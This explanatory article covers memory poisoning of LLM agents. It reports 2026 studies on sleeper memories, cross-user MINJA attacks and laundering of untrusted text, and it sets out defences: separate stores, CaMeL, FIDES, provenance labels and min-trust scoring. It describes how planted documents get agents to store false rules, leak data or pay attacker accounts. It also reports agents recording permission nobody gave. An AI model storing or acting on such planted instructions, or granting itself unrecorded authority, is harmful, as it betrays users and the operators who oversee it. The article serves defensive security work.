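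For the storage test, the researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a document with an attacker goal. In 500 of them, the goal was to shift the assistant's conversation, for example towards a brand or a political view. In the other 200, it was to make the assistant take an action, such as sending backups to an outside address. The researchers developed a single reusable attack text and inserted it into realistic documents, including legal filings, news articles and code.

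When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversation goals and 91.5% of the action goals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. Claude's reputation for resisting this attack therefore comes from its low rate on action goals. The models usually stored less when a separate program decided what to save, because the false memory then had to get past two models. GPT-5.5's rates, for example, fell to 75% and 46.5%.

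The results also depended on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. Sonnet still resisted the action goals in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers take as a sign that its safety training plays a part.

To study the later stages, the researchers put false memories into the store themselves. This let them test Sonnet on as many memories as the other models, even though it had stored few. Half the later tasks were related to the false memory.

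On related tasks, the agents in the paper retrieved the poisoned memory 94% to 98% of the time. Once the memory was in the context, they took the attacker's action in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases on related tasks, but in only 6% to 17% on unrelated ones. These action rates don't account for failures to store the memory. The paper's introduction describes its headline figure of 60–89% as the share of stored memories that the assistant retrieved, but the results tables support the abstract, which describes it as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's action.

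A separate analysis connects all three stages, using the memories that one fixed attack actually managed to store. These are the results for related agent tasks, with another model choosing which memories to retrieve:

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
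| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |

Sonnet's 100% figures come from only three cases, but they are consistent with the larger test, in which it acted on 60% of relevant memories. Its protection comes almost entirely from refusing to store the text, so an entry added another way, such as by a script that edits the memory file, would be much more likely to influence it. For unrelated agent tasks, no model's overall rate exceeded 5%.

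The kind of action and the agent's job also mattered. Instructions to leak data were among the hardest to get into memory, but agents acted on them more often than on any other kind once they were stored, in 44% to 67% of cases depending on the model. Agents doing server administration carried out the attacker's goal in 27 of 30 cases, while those managing social media did so in 5 of 54. This may be because server administration agents routinely run commands and move files, so another upload is not unusual for them.

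Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had already worked and repeated them on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each product stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This confirms that the results carry over to real products, but because the attacks were chosen for their earlier success, it is weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed there.

### Defences against sleeper memories

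The researchers tested four defences that change what the model is told. The first adds a fixed warning to the system prompt against saving memories from outside content. The second uses a longer warning that an automated process refined through repeated trials. The third puts markers around the document, marking it as untrusted, and adds a reminder after it. The fourth combines the fixed warning with the markers.

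The table shows how often each model still stored the conversation goals. The number after the slash is the rate against an adaptive attacker, who developed the attack text against the defended prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 64% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Fixed warning | 97% / 93% | 95% / 90% | 21% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 99% | 89% / 97% |
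| Refined warning | 0% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 65% | 0% / 25% |
| Markers | 70% / 84% | 5% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 3% | 79% / 67% |
| Warning and markers | 16% / 26% | 2% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 68% / 56% |

No defence is best for every model. The refined warning performs very well on Kimi until the attacker adapts to it, and markers work well on GPT-5.5 but poorly on its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.4. Operators should therefore repeat the test when they change models. Neither warning stopped the assistants from saving what users directly asked them to remember.

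Pulipaka and colleagues also had small open-weight models scan documents for hidden instructions. The best, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text. All these defences act before storage, so they do nothing about a false memory that is already stored.

### Newer models and fuller memories

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), agents stored 98% of attacks on average and acted on about 60%. ExpeL, an agent that rewrites experiences before saving them, was the least affected, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Leaking sensitive information was the least successful attack goal in this paper. Pulipaka and colleagues found the opposite after retrieval, so the ranking of goals probably depends on the test.

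In tests of GPT-5.6 Luna published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues found that the agent retrieved planted text in 90% of later tasks when its memory system was A-MEM, but in only 33% when it was Graphiti. In one banking run they inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left out the instruction. When agents did retrieve planted text, they acted on it in about 23% of tasks with four of the systems and 14% with Mem0.

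These rates are far below those for sleeper memories, but the difference doesn't prove that newer models are safer, because Pulipaka and colleagues' highest figures are for tasks chosen to fit the false memory, while Yang and colleagues ran whatever tasks came next in a series. The wording of the planted text also matters. When the researchers had another model refine it for each memory system, the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64% with Letta and from 23% to 47% with A-MEM.

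With Letta and the unrefined text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 15% of later tasks, all within 17% of the runs. With A-MEM, it did so in 21% of tasks, spread across 46% of the runs. A poisoned agent on Letta therefore seems to misbehave on most tasks, so a few test tasks would probably reveal it, whereas one on A-MEM may pass several in a row.

In longer runs mixing several kinds of work, the attack faded with the other four systems but held steady at around 15% with Letta, even after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the context. When the runs began with a harmless history, however, Letta returned the planted text in only 8% of tasks, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what reached the core memory. With A-MEM and Memora, the harmless history mainly reduced how often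 agents retrieved the planted text. When they did retrieve it, they were about as likely to act on it as they were without that history.

### Why models rely on their memory

Agents act on retrieved entries partly because memory would be useless if they didn't. Users want an assistant to apply their preferences without asking them to confirm each time, and a false preference looks the same as a real one. Pulipaka and colleagues call the main failure "contextual assimilation", in which the model treats the planted entry as helpful background and works it into an otherwise normal response. Their comparison of related and unrelated tasks supports this, because the entry's relevance to the task mattered much more than it would if models simply obeyed any instruction in their memory.

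Records of past work also influence an agent by serving as examples. Srivastava and He argue that agents copy the pattern of tasks marked as successful without checking who did them or whether they actually succeeded. Repetition may strengthen this effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a planted entry and the copies an agent later writes of it can together look like an established practice. *MemIncept*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that does this deliberately, using a set of ordinary-looking records that together steer the agent. Its success rates are comparable to those of attacks that use openly malicious records.

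These explanations fit the behaviour, but none of the experiments isolates the cause inside the model. An operator can still act on them, for example by deleting a line that ranks stored preferences above default rules. This is easily done, although Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it won't achieve much alone.

### What stops a planted entry from taking effect

An entry is most likely to go unretrieved when the task has little to do with it, and the choice of retriever affects how often that happens. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an embedding search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. When they cut the number retrieved from 15 to 5, the search returned conversation-related false memories for 3–6% of unrelated queries, down from 34–44%. It still returned them for at least 90% of related queries. The cut made no difference for memories about agent actions, which the search returned for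 98% or more of unrelated tasks, probably because they read like general working rules. A model that chose memories by relevance returned them for only 13–19% of unrelated tasks. Retrieving fewer entries can also drop a safeguard, as the invoice example shows, so rules that must always apply shouldn't depend on retrieval.

An agent can also retrieve the entry and not act on it, either silently or while telling the user that something is wrong. Only a warning leads anyone to the planted entry. Across related and unrelated tasks, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of the 134 cases where it didn't pursue the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5 did so in 12 of 108, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1 of 94. Silently ignoring the entry prevents the immediate harm but leaves it in memory, where the agent may retrieve it again during a more closely related task.

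User confirmation is the last step and could stop the action even if everything else has failed. These experiments don't measure how often people would catch a steered action, but that surely depends on what the agent shows them. A user is more likely to approve "Pay Harlow Paper £420?" than "Pay £420 to an account that Harlow Paper has never used, based on an email from 3 March?", which gives them a reason to stop.

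Memory entries must also be unable to change the requirement to ask for confirmation. An attacker can plant a false entry that the user dislikes confirmations, and the reordering attack shows that an agent may run a check after the action it was supposed to guard. In the invoice example, the payment software itself could compare the account number with a supplier register that the agent can't edit, and refuse to pay a new account until a person has phoned Harlow Paper on a number already on file.

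## Keeping trusted and untrusted material in separate stores

The supplier register protects the invoice agent because the agent can read it but can't change it. An operator can extend this arrangement to everything the agent looks up by dividing the retrieval store according to who can write to each part. A false email may still mislead the model, but it can no longer displace the company's own rules from the context.

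### Dividing the store

1. Sort the writers in the inventory by how far you would trust each of them to direct the agent. Working for the company isn't enough. *When Agents Remember Too Much* counts employees, contractors and vendors among the possible attackers, and they know the names and projects that make a false message convincing.
2. Set up three stores. The curated store holds material that a named person has approved, such as the handbook and the supplier register. The outside store holds web pages, incoming emails and other people's documents. The unreviewed store holds what the agent writes itself, including notes, summaries and draft procedures, because these mix the user's words with text from strangers.
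3. Give each store its own write credentials. The program that loads emails gets a key to the outside store only, and the agent gets a key to the unreviewed store only. Nothing writes to the curated store except the tool that records approvals.
4. Scope the agent's own memory by user and by task, taking the user's identity from the login and never from the text. With a separate memory for each user, MINJA's false records would have stayed with the attacker. Scoping by task keeps notes from inbox monitoring out of payment runs. The price is that agents learn less from one another's work.
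5. Query each store separately and take a fixed number of results from each. However many outside entries an attacker plants, they then can't push out the curated ones.

Dash and colleagues also recommend isolating sources and narrowly limiting what an agent may save. They point out that when the model generates an instruction to save something, agents typically carry it out without a check. Withholding the credential needed for the write is a crude check, and it works even when the text looks harmless.

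### Why a metadata filter is weaker

A simpler arrangement keeps everything in one index, tags each entry as "curated" or "outside", and filters searches by tag. Because the tags are stored in the same index, a program that can write an entry can usually write its tag too, so an agent tricked into saving a false rule might save it as curated. With separate stores, an agent without a key to the curated store can't do this, even if the attacker has fooled it completely. Write access to a shared index may also let a program alter or delete genuine entries.

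Every query also has to include the filter. If a developer leaves it out of one, that search returns everything. Forgetting to query a separate store returns too little, which is usually the safer mistake.

Filtering also works better before the search ranks documents than after. In the invoice example, the planted notice pushed the rule about phoning the supplier out of the top three. Removing the notice after the search doesn't bring the rule back, but removing it before the ranking would keep the rule in the top three.

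This argument for separate permissions is based on how the software works, and no measured comparison supports it. A partition within a shared database protects as well as a separate database if the database enforces separate write credentials for each partition. Overly broad credentials remove that protection, as they did in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit.

### What each store may influence

| Store | May supply | May not supply |
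|---|---|---|
| Curated | Permissions, standing instructions, payment details, procedures, facts | Anything its approver had no authority to decide |
| Outside | Facts for an answer, with the source shown | Permissions, standing instructions, payment details, saved procedures |
| Unreviewed | Progress on the same user's task, hints on where to look, drafts for review | Permissions, standing instructions, payment details, procedures that run without review |

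The limits depend on how the agent uses an entry, because the same fact can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes an attack in which an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent saves the address and later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. An address the agent uses to send messages therefore needs the same protection as a bank account number.

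Under these rules, the notice about Harlow Paper's new account goes into the outside store. If someone asks whether Harlow has written about its bank details, the agent can say yes and cite the email. When the invoice arrives, the agent takes the account number and the rule about phoning from the curated store, where the number still ends in 4471. It can report the conflict, but the payment software won't accept 9026. The £420 also comes from outside, so the software should compare it with a purchase order. Otherwise a dishonest supplier could overcharge without changing the account number.

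### CaMeL: planning before reading

Write permissions control what enters a store, but the model may later read from several stores in one context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* describes access control as a yes-or-no gate and recommends adding information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and carries that label over to anything derived from it.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, combines such tracking with a strict separation between planning and reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. CaMeL would handle the request "Pay Harlow's latest invoice" as follows.

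1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Harlow's account in the register and makes the payment. It hasn't seen the invoice.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the invoice text in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A second, quarantined model extracts the amount. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't make it send or pay anything.
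4. The interpreter attaches permissions, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of the arguments against that tool's policy. If the program had taken the account number from an email, a policy requiring one from the register would block the payment.

The first three steps protect the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. The last two steps protect the data flow, meaning the values that reach each tool.

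Both protections are necessary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs harmless office tasks with planted attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning first is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, such as a payment.

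Planning first can also fail when the user's request is too open. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks and asked it to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program that selected tools according to the file's contents, which gave control back to the attacker.

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents in which a coordinating agent passed a summary of a database to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the summary as part of its instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' fix passes values like this summary through a separate data channel. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never once the separate channel was added.

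### FIDES: labelling what the planner has read

A CaMeL program is fixed before the agent reads anything, which is awkward when the next step depends on what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planning model can go on making decisions during the task. Each piece of data has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and labels combine by a simple rule:

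T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", so a result is trusted only if all its inputs were trusted. FIDES applies this rule in the following steps.

1. The context starts as trusted, since it holds only the system prompt and the user's request.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted fields in the same result stay visible.
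3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, also labelled U.
4. If the planner has to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but from then on its whole context is untrusted.
5. Before a tool call, the software checks the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, and the labels of any arguments that the tool's policy protects.

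A policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the body. A payment policy could require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted payment reference. Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise for step 4, in which the quarantined model may answer only yes or no. An attacker can do little with a single bit, so a policy may let the planner read the answer and continue. Their experiments didn't use this option.

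FIDES also tracks confidentiality. A label can list who may read a document, and anything derived from two documents is open only to people on both lists.

A poisoned memory's label also has to last until the next session. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example much like Harlow's, in which an agent stores an invoice with a false account on Monday and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. The SPA system stores the value, its label and a short description separately. Tuesday's planner receives only the description, which Monday's planner wrote before any tool ran. During execution, the system retrieves the value with its original label, so the check on the payment tool still applies.

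### The cost in completed tasks

These designs also stop some legitimate work. The comparisons below use different baselines, so the rows can't rank the designs against each other.

| Design | Test | Compared with | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with checks (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o, average of four settings | Plain agent without checks | 84% to 50% |
| CaMeL without policy checks (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | The same agents without CaMeL | Down 21.6 points |
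| CaMeL with policy checks (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking tasks, two models | CaMeL without policy checks | Roughly halved, to 37.5% |
| SPA with checks (Girrens and Wang) | AgentDojo, single requests | SPA without checks | 53.0% to 29.0% |
| SPA with checks (Girrens and Wang) | AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | SPA without checks | 62.5% to 35.3% |

*SecureClaw (2026)*, which presents a rival design, tests an adapted version of CaMeL. That version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 of those tasks but let a few attacks through.

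With FIDES, hiding text from the planner lowered scores by about 24 points before any check ran, and the checks lowered them by another 11. Better models handle hidden text more easily. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by an average of 13.4 points. Those tests had no policies switched on, so they don't show that the checks themselves now reduce scores less.

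The checks mostly block tasks in which outside text supplies a protected value. In SPA's single-request test, they stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the agent was about to pass an untrusted tool result to a protected tool as an argument. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A company with a good supplier register could allow some of these tasks by taking the account number from the register instead, but someone would have to maintain it.

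The same tests provide less evidence about whether the checks protect against poisoned memories. In SPA's test over several requests, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without the checks and 0.2% with them, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, though they warn that this doesn't show it is immune in general. The stronger argument for the checks is that they can stop an attack the model doesn't notice, but only if the operator supplies correct labels and policies.

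### When the agent believes the text

A more basic objection is that these designs prevent untrusted text from redirecting the program, but the agent can still treat that text as true. Garby and colleagues built an agent with information-flow checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the agent did so after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, the same case came up in CaMeL's original evaluation, where it was classed as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

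Quarantining a model doesn't solve this either. Costa and colleagues concede that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then send to the right person.

For consequential actions, the operator can answer this objection by requiring support from the trusted store. Under the strict version, the agent takes the protected value only from that store. A looser version accepts an outside value if it matches a curated one. If the curated account number ends in 4471, an invoice with that number goes through, and one with a number ending in 9026 is stopped. Ordinary software should make the comparison, because a model might accept the email's explanation of why the numbers differ. Girrens and Wang suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a value becomes trusted only after an explicit check.

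Requiring support from the curated store protects answers less than it protects actions. Someone who asks the agent for Harlow's account number may still get the false one and make the payment by hand, so an answer based on outside material should show its source. The curated store may also have no entry to check against, as with a new supplier, and then the action has to wait until someone approves the missing entry.

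### Promoting an entry to the trusted store

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so outside material needs a way to become trusted. Rearranging the agents won't remove this need. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents that keep the most restrictive label they have encountered. Adding agents, or confining sensitive tools to a few of them, reduced how far the labels spread, but no arrangement prevented the loss entirely. The labels in the simulation marked sensitive data, but "untrusted" labels spread by the same kind of rule.

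The approver should be the person responsible for the fact, such as someone in accounts for bank details. The agent shouldn't approve its own material. In Garby and colleagues' system, the planning model can declare untrusted data trusted, a step they call endorsement. Both successful attacks depended on endorsement. Removing it blocked the attack but also reduced the number of tasks completed.

The evidence must be independent of whoever supplied the entry. For Harlow, this means a phone call to the number already on file. Neither a second email from the same sender nor the agent's own note repeating the first email is independent evidence. The approver should then promote only the account number and leave the rest of the email in the outside store.

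Someone needs to read every step of a saved procedure before approving it. Dash and colleagues propose judging entries by what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. These criteria suit procedures well. If the agent later revises an approved procedure, the new version should go back to the unreviewed store until someone has read it.

How often the agent asks for approval affects how carefully people answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing ten tasks. The user can approve ten separate actions, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry on. The paper's agent, Prudentia, adds this choice to FIDES and tells the planner which rules apply, so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, the number of human decisions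 across the completed tasks fell from 36.8 to 19.2 on average, while the completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50% for FIDES.

Endorsing a whole email saves effort, but one mistaken endorsement allows all ten actions, so it is poorly suited to payment details or permissions. The experiment also assumed that reviewers would always decide correctly, so it shows how many requests they would face but not how many bad ones they would catch.

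Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without thinking. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day for promotions. Twelve requests allow five minutes each, enough for a short phone call. With 120 requests, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each and can do little more than judge whether the text looks plausible, which a careful attacker will have made sure it does. An attacker could also create the backlog by submitting many believable changes.

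The operator can limit the number of promotion requests by making them only when an action needs the value, since most emails never lead to such an action. Each request should show the old value, the new value and its source, and the software should fill in these fields itself so that the sender can't word them. If nobody has time to check a request, the value should stay in the outside store, with no automatic approval after a deadline. Harlow's invoice may then be paid late, but that is easier to fix than a transfer to the wrong account.

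## Labelling sources and using the labels in retrieval

Separate stores sort entries into a few large groups, but entries in the same group can deserve very different amounts of trust. A store for outside content may hold a page from a regulator's website next to an email from a stranger, and one of the agent's own notes may combine the two. A source label records which channel an entry came through and how far the operator trusts that channel. The label stays with the entry, so software can check it before the agent acts, show it to the model or use it to rank search results.

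### What to record

Software has to fill in the label when it writes the entry, because later there may be nothing left to check except the text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the source type, time, author, supporting evidence and any transformation of the text. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, adds a scope, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, add the batch and the version of the encoder. For the false notice about Harlow Paper's bank account, the label might look like this:

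| Field | What it records | Harlow's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The channel, and the sender if verified | Incoming email, sender not verified |
| Trust level | The level the operator gives that channel | Untrusted |
| Writer | The program or agent that created the entry | Inbox agent |
| Parents | The texts it derives from | Email of 3 March |
| Transformation | Copied, extracted, summarised or revised | Extracted by a model |
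| Written at | The time on the store's own clock | 3 March, 02:14 |
| Scope | The users and tasks it may serve | Accounts department |
| Batch and versions | The import it arrived in, and the encoder used | Overnight import, current encoder |

The trust level rates the channel an entry came through, not whether the entry is true. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes Aegis, an open-source memory product that Karunanidhi's company builds. Aegis marks the user's messages as internal and marks tool output, web pages and other agents' writes as untrusted. Software can assign these labels automatically because it can identify the channel without knowing the facts.

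A writer may give its own text a lower trust level than its channel allows, but never a higher one. Without this rule, anyone who could write to the store could mark their text as trusted. The words "confirmed by finance" in the email are part of its content, and only a confirmation that the software itself recorded should change the label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also treats an entry without a source as unknown, the lowest of its six trust levels.

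The channel can be hard to identify. Text that a "Summarize with AI" button fills in arrives as the user's own message, so it needs its own channel, with a lower trust level than text the user typed.

### How labels get lost

An entry can lose the record of its untrusted origin when an agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it or a program copies it. Researchers call this laundering. An agent might first store Harlow's email as "an email says that Harlow has a new account", then later summarise it as "Harlow's account ends in 9026". The second version contains no instruction or suspicious wording, and it looks like something the company already knew.

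This happens very often when the software doesn't prevent it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues had several open-weight models write memories from office tasks that contained planted text. In 96% to 100% of the attack cases, the memory presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that two memory products that rewrite what they store turned a tentative false claim into a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

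Laundering can happen without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), every model that wrote memories sometimes recorded permission that nobody had given, in procurement, finance and cybersecurity alike. When two different models acted on the same memories, their rates of unauthorised action differed by less than one percentage point in each field, so replacing the acting model is unlikely to compensate for false permission already in memory.

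*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) offers a useful test for a memory system, in which the tester writes the same claim to memory twice, once from a trusted source and once from an untrusted one. If the agent can then use the two entries interchangeably, the system has lost information it needs.

### Fixing trust when the entry is written

Louck argues that a defence can't safely infer whether an entry is trustworthy from its text or its reconstructed history, because an attacker can influence both. Summarising changes the text and may break the recorded link to its source. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied, which makes the text's recorded source look trustworthy. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that sources appear to agree.

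Louck's design records the origin when the entry is written, and nothing that later happens to the text can raise its trust. As in FIDES, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that processed it. Before a consequential action, ordinary software goes through these steps:

1. Find the value that matters, such as the account number in a payment.
2. Check whether an untrusted entry supplied it. If not, allow the action.
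3. If so, look for the same value in independent trusted sources, and allow the action if at least two of them agree.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to approve this exact action. The approval works once and covers only the stated tool, value and amount, so nobody can swap the account number afterwards.

Louck checked the design with a model checker, a program that works through every state a simplified system can reach. With origin recording switched off, the checker found a way for untrusted text to cause a forbidden action. With the full design, it found none in 3,270 states. The simplified system had only three memory slots and two sessions. Louck extends the result to larger systems partly with a hand-written argument.

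Louck also compared the design with other kinds of defence on eight commercial and open models. The percentages show how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the text | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing the entry's history | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking data within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Fixing trust at the origin | 0% | 0% |

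Louck wrote the versions of the rival defences. The third assumed the memory was clean, which explains why it had no effect. A stricter rule for tracing history, which blocked anything with an unclear origin, stopped the summarising attack completely in a smaller test, but it still let through 74% of the attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the planted text.

The two sources in step 3 have to be independent. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one source got no attacks through, but an attacker who controlled two independent sources got 67% through. When two sources shared a data supplier, attacks got past a simple count of sources just as often, but a check for shared suppliers blocked them. A company's payment register and a confirmation from the bank would count as two sources, but two web pages copied from one press release would not.

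The guarantee depends on correct labels and covers only actions, so a planted entry can still distort an answer. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Louck's method on MPBench and scored the agents' answers as well as their actions. They had the method withhold everything derived from outside text. With GPT-5.6 Terra, successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.7%, but the agent's recall of what users had explicitly asked it to remember also fell, from 75.9% to 9.6%. Most of those requests had reached the agent alongside outside material, so the method withheld them too.

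Louck reported no loss of legitimate use, but that test measured whether the agent could still carry out actions that trusted sources supported. In Li and colleagues' test, 39.4% of attacks still succeeded against a narrower version of the method that checked only security-relevant values. Origin labels therefore work well as a check on actions. Using them to decide what the agent may remember does much more harm to legitimate use, unless the labels apply to pieces of text smaller than a whole entry.

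### The minimum rule

An operator may also want to take an entry's wording into account, since "I think the meeting moved to Tuesday" deserves less weight than a definite statement. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, combines the two scores by taking the lower one:

trust(entry) = min(source score, content score)

The content score can then lower trust but can't raise it above the channel's source score. This matters because an attacker can easily write confidently. Singh's scoring model gave false statements an average of 0.96 when they sounded authoritative and 0.25 when they sounded tentative. If email has a source score of 0.2, the confident notice about Harlow gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2. An uncertain remark by a user with a source score of 0.9 might get min(0.9, 0.25) = 0.25.

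For an entry that derives from others, the same rule has to cover its parents:

trust(derived entry) = min(content score, trust of parent 1, ..., trust of parent n)

A summary of the user's remark and Harlow's email would therefore score at most 0.2, however well the agent wrote it. Singh's simulations show why this second rule is necessary. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time when planted text that arrived through a trusted tool took on the tool's score, but never when the text kept the score of its original source. Singh simulated this inheritance of scores but didn't build the software to track it.

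Singh also tested whether repetition could overcome a low score. Four trusted statements supported the true value, and up to 50 planted statements from a channel with a score of 0.2 supported a false value. The false value never won, although it always did under a simple majority count of the same statements.

This protection works only if false statements get a low enough trust score. Singh's memory treats each statement as evidence, and when only two values compete, a statement with trust score r multiplies the odds of its value by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false value makes it less likely. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. At 0.6 it is 1.5, and 50 repetitions would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. This matches Singh's finding that the protection holds for scores up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

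However, when a channel's score is below 0.5, even a true statement sent through it is treated as evidence that the statement is false. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the memory contained a lot of conflicting information. A supplier who really has changed banks would have this problem, and repeating the message wouldn't help.

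### Limiting what each entry can be used for

Li and colleagues also use a minimum rule, but they rank entries by what they may be used for. Their five levels are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim is given one level for the kind of statement it is and another for the most its source may establish, and the lower of the two applies. For example, a claim in an email that payments under £500 need no approval is worded as a permission, but an email may establish only a description. The agent may therefore report the email's contents but may not treat them as permission to act.

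SAFE-Mem labels text sentence by sentence to avoid withholding too much. When a user shares a web page and asks the agent to remember that they prefer morning flights, the software extracts the preference with only the user's sentence in the model's context. The preference keeps the user's authority, while claims from the page remain descriptions. Before a search, the software uses the user's request to determine which level the answer needs, then removes every entry below that level.

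With GPT-5.6 Terra, this reduced successful attacks on MPBench from 26.7% to 2.6% and raised recall of the users' requests to 86.3%, higher than with no defence. With GPT-4o mini, successful attacks fell from 49.8% to 6.2%. Li and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to forge the author, fake a request to remember something or evade the conflict check. No change raised the success rate by more than 1.4 points, because none affected the channel.

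The labels also record which users an entry's authority covers. This helped against MINJA, the attack in which one user plants false records for another. The health-record agent still wrote code for the wrong patient for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the software blocked it because the patient number came only from entries that belonged to someone else. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it withheld 71.4% of the entries that harmless queries would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. An operator whose users benefit from one another's records may therefore prefer labels to full separation.

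An attacker can still undermine the labels through the user. If a user trusts a recommendation on a web page and saves it, the agent gives it the same authority as the user's own statements.

### What signatures add

A label is useful only if nobody can forge it. To sign a document digitally, a publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This lets the store reject documents from unknown publishers and detect changes made after signing. A signature can also cover the embedding, so the store can detect changes to its numbers even if the text is intact.

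A signature doesn't show that the text is true. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proves that if a store checks only signatures, an attack by an insider with a valid key succeeds exactly as often as it would with no defence. For example, an employee can change a number in a document and sign the new version, and the store will accept it because the signature is valid.

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) shows the effect on a small computer that receives its documents in signed packs. The researchers added 150 false passages to a pack of 950 and signed it with the current key. Both verification programs they tested accepted it. The model then got none of the 30 targeted questions right, although it had answered them all correctly before. It gave the planted answer 14 times, another wrong answer once and no answer 15 times.

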